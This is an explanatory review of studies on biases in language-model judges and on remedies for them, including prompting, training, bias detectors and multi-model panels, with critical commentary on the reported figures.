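| o3-mini | 61.7 | 74.6 | 82.4 | 73.1 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5 | 69.2 | 94.1 | 50.0 | 75.0 |

Agreement with people was low for every judge, partly because 19% of the human verdicts were ties. GPT-4 Turbo gave a tie in only 30% of those cases.

The tests for the six biases are too small for most comparisons because each has only 24 to 34 verdicts. On length, GPT-4 Turbo was right in 31 of 34 verdicts, which gives a 95% interval of about 77% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 34 verdicts seem to come from 17 pairs, each shown in two orders. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was right only seven times, is still convincing. On empty references, Qwen2.5-7B leads GPT-4 Turbo by a single verdict.

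### Explanations, second thoughts and repetition

Gu and colleagues tested the remedies on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a judge with plenty of room for improvement. In self-validation, the judge reviewed its own verdict. For repetition, they ran the judge five times and took the majority verdict, the mean score or the best score.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Agreement with people | Same verdict in both orders | Length | Empty reference | Nested instruction |
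| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 54.72 | 68.78 | 20.59 | 23.08 | 58.33 |
| Verdict with explanation | 52.47 | 48.97 | 35.29 | 38.46 | 41.67 |
| Self-validation | 54.86 | 69.31 | 23.53 | 23.08 | 41.67 |
| Majority of five | 54.68 | 70.11 | 26.47 | 23.08 | 54.17 |
| Mean of five | 54.72 | 69.58 | 11.76 | 26.92 | 50.00 |
| Best of five | 51.95 | 58.72 | 5.88 | 19.23 | 37.50 |

Asking for an explanation made the judge much more sensitive to the order of the answers. Its consistency fell by almost 20 percentage points, or about 520 of 2,633 pairs, which is far too many to be chance. The judge did better on length (12 correct verdicts instead of 7) and on empty references (10 instead of 6), but worse on nested instructions (10 instead of 14). All three changes are small enough to be chance. Gu and colleagues suspect that giving explanations introduces deeper biases into the judge,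 but they didn't test this.

Self-validation did little, perhaps because, as they suggest, the model was too confident to change its mind.

Taking the majority verdict of five runs made about 35 more pairs consistent but left agreement with people unchanged. Gu and colleagues credit this to averaging out randomness, but the runs were at temperature 0, so they must have been nearly identical, with little randomness to remove. Taking the mean score worked about as well as taking the majority on the two large tests. Taking the best score clearly made the results worse, presumably because one overly generous run is enough to decide the result.

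Of the recommended steps, using a strong model has much better evidence than taking a majority vote over repeated runs. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised consistency by 11.5 points and agreement with people by 6.8 points, while majority voting raised consistency by 1.3 points and did not improve agreement.

### The two votes of three models

Gu and colleagues also took majority votes from two groups of three models. The first group was GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and the second had Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama.

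| Percent | Vote with Llama 3 8B | Vote with Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B alone | GPT-4 Turbo alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with people | 57.66 | 58.19 | 56.54 | 61.54 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 32.28 | 70.98 | 63.50 | 80.31 |
| Length | 26.47 | 64.71 | 64.71 | 91.18 |
| Concreteness | 64.28 | 71.43 | 71.43 | 89.29 |
| Empty reference | 46.15 | 69.23 | 69.23 | 65.38 |
| Content continuation | 87.50 | 91.67 | 91.67 | 95.83 |
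| Nested instruction | 66.67 | 45.83 | 45.83 | 70.83 |
| Familiar knowledge | 62.50 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 100.00 |

Both votes agreed with people more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but less often than GPT-4 Turbo alone, which was a member of both groups.

The first vote's consistency of 32% is strange because it is lower than any member's. On at least 49% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo must both have been consistent. Whenever they also agreed with each other, the vote was consistent too. So they must have disagreed on at least 17% of the pairs, where the very inconsistent Llama model or the rule for three-way splits decided the result. That is possible, but Gu and colleagues don't comment on it.

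The second vote's scores for the six biases are identical to Qwen2.5-7B's. This could happen on length, where Qwen scored between the other two models, but it is much less likely on all six tests, since Qwen was the best of the three on empty references and the worst on nested instructions. There may be a copying error, or the voting rule may have relied on Qwen when the models disagreed. Gu and colleagues conclude from the two votes that the choice of members matters a great deal. That may well be true, but six of the eight comparisons may reflect only Qwen's own performance.

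### Warnings, rubrics and reasoning in the prompt

The simplest change to a prompt is to warn the judge about bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, told Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, to avoid specific biases. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6% when the correct answer was much shorter than the wrong one, and from 65.6% to 66.4% when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the wrong answer. When the correct answer had a negative tone, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.6%.

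In a 2026 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight more elaborate set-ups. The five judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 and 2025. They judged 400 MT-Bench pairs, 200 of LLMBar's misleading pairs and 375 pairs made to measure specific biases.

The main results cover the plain prompt and four of the other set-ups:

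- Swap: the judge sees both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- Rubric: the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and gives its verdict separately.
- Reasoning first: the judge must analyse the answers step by step before its verdict.
- Combined: one prompt asks for both the rubric scores and the analysis, and the judge answers it in both orders. Disagreements again count as ties.

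The remaining four include repeated calls to one model at different temperatures, a vote across model families, and a prompt with a reference answer. The table shows each judge's percent agreement with the human verdict on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
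| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Testing four changes to the plain prompt on five judges gives 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one would look significant by chance on average, even if no change had any effect. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

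The combined set-up's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant after the correction. Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning first remains significant in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in McNemar's test (p = 0.004), which uses only the pairs where one set-up was right and the other wrong. The threshold at that step of the correction is about 0.0028. The disagreement between the tests is probably why the abstract lists three gains that remain significant while the discussion mentions two.

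Soumik's main claim is that a cheap model with the right set-up can beat the best judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest and cost about $0.001 per comparison, compared with about $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it led Claude by only six pairs out of 400.

### When ties help and when they hurt

Part of the gain on MT-Bench may come from calling more ties rather than from better judgment. People called a tie in 97 of the 400 pairs, and Soumik counts a verdict as correct only if it matches theirs exactly. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined one. It gained 30 correct verdicts overall, so the extra ties could account for much of the improvement. Claude's gain has a different source, since it called fewer ties with the combined prompt (50 instead of 98) and still agreed with people more often.

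On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. Swapping the answers lowered the accuracy of all five judges there, by 11.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined set-up reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, although it was among Llama's best set-ups on MT-Bench. Asking the judges to reason first raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged, and raised that of the other three by 3 or 4 points.

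This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that explanations are harmful. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo produce the verdict and explanation together, whereas Soumik required the analysis first and used stronger models. Either difference could explain the contrast. The order could matter because an explanation that comes after the verdict can't affect it.

### Better agreement with more length bias

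Soumik's third dataset measures biases directly. The two answers in most pairs should tie, so length bias, for example, is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. Position bias was negligible, but the other results were less reassuring.

| Judge | Formatting, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning first | Length, combined |
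| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The formatting test compares plain prose with the same content presented using headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict lowered this bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined prompt raised it to 0.73 for Claude and barely changed it for Gemini.

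To see whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. (Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked the first answer all 30 times.) Two people are too few to show whether people in general share the preference, especially as these two agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The preference also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer to every mathematics question, where a clear layout may improve the answer, but its bias was only 0.25 for creative writing.

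The combined prompt moved four of the five judges toward longer answers. GPT-4o had almost no length bias with the plain prompt and a clear one with the combined prompt. The rubric may be partly responsible, since completeness and depth are easier to find in a long answer. It can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o's bias rose nearly as much when it reasoned without a rubric. With only 50 pairs, small changes such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's could be due to chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more often under the combined prompt, even though they favoured long answers more.

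### Training a judge to ignore surface cues

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and a way to train judges against the biases it measures. The benchmark sorts twelve biases into four groups:

- Superficial quality: length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness (confident wording), sycophancy (agreeing with the user), sentiment and concreteness.
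- Context: bandwagon, and superficial reflection, in which a phrase between the answers makes the second look like a considered revision of the first.
- Presentation: position.
- Diversity: gender and race.

The researchers separate bias from error. If a judge misses a factual mistake because it doesn't know the subject, they call that an error. They therefore leave out two entries from older test sets: a failure to notice broken logic and a preference for familiar knowledge.

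Bias injection starts with a pair of answers, one of which people have chosen as better. For the superficial biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. In one example, the correct answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one is that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater. For the context biases, only the surrounding text changes, for example by adding that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. For position, the worse answer moves to the front. For gender and race, the better answer gets an opening such as "I am a woman."

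Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed rewritten pairs in which the originally better answer no longer seemed better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the order of quality was unchanged in 97.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before it

This rate excludes verdicts that go from wrong to right, which the paper lists separately. The change in accuracy in the last column follows from these counts.

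| Judge | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | −20.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | −4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | −4.9 points |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | −2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 points |

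Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so the paper's claim that even strong judges are highly susceptible rests partly on changes that largely offset each other. Some of these changes are probably noise. Others may come from opposite biases, since a judge that favours the second answer is right more often when the better answer is moved there.

Prometheus, Auto-J-13B and JudgeLM-7B, three models trained specifically to judge, were among the most biased of the 18 judges in the test. Training a model to judge evidently doesn't make it fair. The result doesn't show that the training is harmful, because the three models are also small and relatively old.

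### Reinforcement and contrast

To train fairer judges, the researchers had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that emphasize a biasing feature, such as a confident tone. GPT-4o also checked that the original good answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples. They then trained each type of judge with a different method.

Judges that write out a verdict were trained with reinforcement learning. The model first learns from a small set of examples in which GPT-4o reasons about possible bias. It then writes four judgments of each pair of answers. A judgment earns 1 point if it picks the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and loses half a point if the format is wrong. Training makes judgments that score above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely.

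Scoring models, such as reward models, produce only a number. For these, the researchers used contrastive learning, which compares the score of the good answer, s⁺, with the scores of the ordinary bad answer, s⁻, and the biased bad answers, s̃ᵢ:

Loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ) ) ]

The constant τ, here 0.5, controls how sharply the formula separates the scores. Suppose the good answer scores 2, an ordinary bad one 1, and a confident but bad one 1.5. The fraction is then about 0.67. Without the confident answer it would be 0.88, so most of the loss comes from that answer's score. Training reduces the loss by lowering that score and raising the good answer's.

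The table shows the results for judges built from Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. All figures are percentages.

| Type of judge and training | Accuracy before injection | Accuracy after injection | BSR | *JudgeBench* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written verdicts, no training | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| Written verdicts, trained without biased examples | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| Written verdicts, trained with biased examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
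| Scores, contrastive training without biased examples | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Scores, contrastive training with biased examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |

The biased examples account for most of the improvement. A scoring model trained on them with an ordinary pairwise method reached a BSR of 14.4%, so the contrastive formula added only about two points. In both types of judge, the biased examples reduced accuracy on *JudgeBench* by about four points. Too many of them did more damage, and when half of the training pairs were biased, the score of the judge with written verdicts fell from 61.6% to 53.2% on RMB, another general test.

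Both trained judges were about five points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored confident wording or bold type should do about equally well on both. In nearly all the superficial tests, as in the training data, the worse answer has the attractive feature, so the judges may have learned to mark it down, which would be a new bias in the opposite direction. Checking this would require adding the same features to the better answer and seeing whether the judge still chose it, but the researchers report no such test.

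The training and test data also covered the same twelve biases, so the results don't show how the method handles a bias absent from training. The closest evidence comes from OffsetBias, a rival method in the same comparison, which trains on wrong answers with a less specific set of attractive features. Its BSR was 20.5% for written verdicts, almost the same as that of a judge trained with no biased examples. This suggests that what a judge learns about some biases transfers poorly to others, so training against a list of known biases will probably leave unlisted ones in place.

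### A second model that looks for bias

Most companies that sell access to a model don't let customers retrain it freely. Yang, Bao and colleagues therefore leave the judge unchanged and add a separate model, the reasoning-based bias detector:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases.
3. It writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased.
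4. If so, the judge reads the analysis and judges again.
5. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a fixed limit.

The researchers trained detectors of four sizes on about 1,670 analyses written by a larger reasoning model, keeping only the analyses that reached the right conclusion. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right about the original pair and wrong about the altered one.

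The next table shows how the 8-billion-parameter detector changed the accuracy of four of the eight judges, all from 2024. For position, accuracy is the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders.

| Judge | Length | Position | Majority opinion | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71.6 → 91.2% | 54.4 → 61.0% | 51.8 → 58.8% | 82.4 → 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6 → 87.0% | 59.8 → 63.9% | 59.6 → 68.8% | 69.5 → 83.0% |
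| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 → 92.0% | 34.6 → 43.4% | 34.6 → 54.0% | 64.4 → 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.9 → 93.7% | 55.8 → 66.4% | 66.3 → 71.9% | 87.4 → 89.9% |

Explaining why a verdict is biased helps a judge more than only warning that it is. GPT-4o's accuracy on length bias rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with the warning alone, and to 91.2% with both the warning and the reasons.

The large gains on length call for some caution because the test compares a correct answer given as a bare number with an incorrect but fully worked solution to a mathematics problem. A judge might reasonably not favour a number without any working, and few real comparisons look like this.

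Llama 3.1 8B's result is also suspiciously good. With the detector, it judged 92% of the altered pairs correctly, but only 44% of pairs correctly in both their original and altered versions. So it judged at most 52% of the original pairs correctly, even though the correct answers in those pairs included their working. Removing a length bias shouldn't make a judge far better at the hard version of a task than at the normal one. Either the detector solved the problems for the judge or it steered the judge toward the shorter answer. Yang, Bao and colleagues noticed that detectors trained without written analyses tended to treat the shorter answer as correct.

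False alarms are another concern. The best detector was right 82.8% of the time on a test in which half the verdicts were biased, but claims about majority opinion affected only 12.5% of verdicts on average. If the detector is equally accurate on biased and unbiased verdicts, in 1,000 verdicts it would correctly flag about 104 of the 125 biased ones and wrongly flag about 150 of the 875 unbiased ones. A judge can ignore these false alarms, though a weak judge may fail to do so.

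The detector can also have biases of its own. In the paper's main example, it cites GPT-4o-mini's small size as one reason to conclude that the model followed the majority. Small size is a reason to suspect the judge in general, but it isn't evidence about this particular verdict.

Yang, Bao and colleagues also tested the detector beyond its training data. Its training examples of length bias came only from mathematics, but it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%, and a larger version raised it to 88.2%. It also helped when a prompt combined a length difference with a claim about the majority. Both tests used biases from its training, so they show that it can handle new subjects and combinations of biases, but not whether it can handle new kinds of bias. Each check takes about 6.6 seconds and costs about $0.0024, more than twice what Soumik paid for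 a complete comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Do reasoning models judge more fairly?

A reasoning model reasons at length before it answers, so it might detect its own bias without a special prompt, but the evidence is mixed. None of the four reasoning models in Gu and colleagues' experiment was as consistent as GPT-4 Turbo when the order of the answers changed. They did well on the tests for length and nested instructions, but three of the four did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on empty references.

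Gu and colleagues single out Gemini 2.0 Thinking because it matched people 78.3% of the time when they preferred "model 2", compared with 69.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But it matched them only 65.4% of the time when they preferred "model 1". People preferred each almost exactly equally often, as they would if the labels meant the first and second answers shown and every pair appeared in both orders. If so, the 78.3% is a sign of position bias toward the second answer. By the same measure, o3-mini favored the first answer (72.3% agreement for "model 1" and 60.2% for "model 2"), and GPT-4 Turbo showed almost no bias.

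*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* is more positive and concludes that strong reasoning reduces bias. Its three examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, had rates between 10.2% and 12.3%. However, Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had almost the same rate at 12.4%. The differences between individual biases were larger:

| Bias | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
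| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 25.4% |
| Bandwagon | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 22.6% |
| Length | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 13.0% |
| Race | 12.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 16.9% |

Changes in order affected the three reasoning models much less than they affected Kimi, but length affected two of the three more. These models also differ in size, training and developer, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

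The training experiment comes closer to doing so. The researchers first trained one version of their judge to give only its verdict and another to reason before giving it, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. The verdict-only version had a BSR of 14.3%, and the reasoning version had a BSR of 10.8%. When the reasoning examples came from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o, the BSR was 14.1%, so copying another model's reasoning helps only if the examples are good.

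All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer judge, rarely changed its verdict when the answers were reordered, even though Norman and colleagues had limited its reasoning. The strongest models may therefore no longer need long reasoning to avoid position bias. Testing whether the same is true of length and formatting bias would require running the same 2026 judge with its reasoning on and off.

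### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in their side effects, as the table shows.

| Remedy | What it reduced | What it worsened or may worsen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation alongside the verdict | Possibly length and empty-reference bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Position bias |
| Majority of repeated runs | Noise, and order-dependent verdicts very slightly | Nothing clear |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Formatting bias in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Length bias, especially in GPT-4o |
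| Rubric, reasoning and both orders | Disagreement with people on MT-Bench for three of five judges | Length bias in four of five judges; false ties when one answer is clearly better |
| Training on biased examples | Overall sensitivity to the twelve biases it covered | Accuracy on *JudgeBench*; possibly a dislike of confident or well-formatted answers |
| Bias detector | Errors from length, order, majority claims and tone | Possibly a preference for short answers; false alarms |

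None of these experiments produced a remedy for self-preference. The most direct attempt so far, a prompt that has the judge compare one quality at a time, only partly worked.

Length bias is the hardest to correct by prompting. Soumik found no set-up that reduced it in every judge, and the most successful prompt on MT-Bench usually increased it. An evaluator who adds a rubric or a reasoning step should therefore repeat the length test, because the result under the old prompt may no longer hold.

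## Panels of several judges and the errors they share

A panel, or jury, combines the verdicts of several different judge models. Prompts and training mostly reduce biases that the evaluator already knows about. A panel can also reduce unknown biases if its members' biases differ in direction. For example, if one judge scores an answer 0.6 points too high and two others score it 0.3 too low, their average is exactly right. But if all three score it 0.6 too high, the average is also 0.6 too high.

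### How a panel reaches a verdict

The evaluator first chooses the members, usually from different companies in the hope that they make different mistakes. There are then several ways to combine their judgments:

- Voting works for labels such as "correct" and "wrong". The most common label wins, and the evaluator needs a rule for ties.
- Averaging works for scores. A judge that uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 affects the ranking more than one that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8, unless the evaluator rescales the scores first.
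- Weighting gives some members more influence, usually those that agreed best with people on an earlier sample.
- In a discussion, the members read one another's verdicts and reasons before they decide.

Discussion among the judges can help, because one may point out a mistake that the others missed. But a persuasive wrong argument can also spread, and judges may follow the majority. In tests by Ye and colleagues, telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that most people preferred an answer changed many of its verdicts.

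### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere, made an early case for panels. It compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4 on six datasets. Most of the datasets tested question answering. For these, each judge decided whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the panel took a majority vote. On the Arena-Hard prompts, the panel averaged its members' scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority.

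The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators on three of the question sets, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did Haiku and GPT-3.5 on their own. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on each of the first two sets, and 0.006 lower on the third. Its main advantage was that the evaluator didn't have to know in advance which member would do best.

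GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions also depended on the prompt. The researchers suspected it was using its background knowledge instead of just comparing an answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

The panel's ranking of the models on Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking by Chatbot Arena's voters, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the panel's two best members. The ranking seems to have included only nine models, so a few swaps between neighbouring models could account for these differences.

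The result on favouritism is more important. On two sets of multi-step questions, the researchers compared the accuracy each judge reported for each model with the accuracy people reported. The standard deviation of the differences was lowest for the panel, at 2.2, and highest for GPT-3.5, at 6.1, with GPT-4 in between. A judge that was equally generous to every model would have a standard deviation of zero, so this figure measures the uneven errors that can change a ranking. On one of the two sets, every model that also served as a judge got its most generous score from itself. A panel of three reduces this self-preference to about a third, provided the other two judges don't share it, as models from the same family might.

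The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. At the time, it cost $1.25 per million input tokens (word pieces) and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. But a panel isn't always better than one strong judge, as the two three-model votes in Gu and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Why shared errors limit the gain

Suppose that n judges each have an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error comes from n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

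Variance of the mean = [ nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ² ] / n² = σ² × ( r + (1 − r)/n )

More judges shrink the second part, (1 − r)/n, but not the first. With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as precise as the panel:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges is equivalent to more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

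| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula covers only variance, so it leaves out any bias that is the same on every item. If each of five judges adds 5 points to model A's score on every question, the panel adds 5 points too. Correlation measures only whether the judges' errors vary together, and a constant error doesn't vary, so a panel with uncorrelated errors can still have a large bias.

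### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. Using multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, they compared pairs of models on the questions both had got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer to these questions 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

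Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would presumably also choose those more often. Faulty answer keys could add to the overlap too, since two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Still, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

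On Helm, accuracy predicted shared errors better than having the same developer did. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, and having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8. An evaluator who picks the best model from each company therefore avoids the shared errors associated with a common developer but may increase those associated with high accuracy.

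The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. These "judges" overrated less accurate models by accepting wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated more accurate models by rejecting right answers to questions they had got wrong. A real judge reads the answer and may rate it above its own, so the effect could be smaller in practice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that do read the answers. They first measured how similar two models are with a statistic called CAPA:

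CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is the formula for Cohen's kappa with two changes. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew one at random using its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the same probability for two unrelated models that put as much probability on the correct answers as these two do. If there are four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.7 on average, c_exp is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.76, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and high accuracy alone doesn't raise CAPA.

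Nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. When the same questions were multiple choice, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

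Models similar to a judge are often better models, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was still significant for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The adjustment uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which may not fully capture the quality of the written answers. The researchers also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, the members of a panel of the strongest judges would share errors with each other and with the strongest models they evaluate.

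### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number to a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Three of the four tests use datasets in which 100 people labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. In the fourth test, RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot answers.

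On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if judges with the same error rates had erred independently.

| Test | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
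| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without gold labels. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points higher than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. This fits the Cohere results, in which the panel also did about as well as its best member and better than a typical one.

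People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings, but this can't explain the whole correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Simulated panels of ten people, made by drawing ten human labels for each MNLI item, were equivalent to 5.8. That figure may be too high, because drawing labels at random doesn't preserve individual annotators' habits.

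Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The correlation between errors was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

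In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on items from the same three sentence datasets and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. The judges differed from those in the smaller panel, but more than tripling the panel's size evidently didn't help. The researchers also measured how well the judges' votes reproduce the distribution of human opinions about an item. By this measure, the 32 judges were as good as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most 4.0 such labels.

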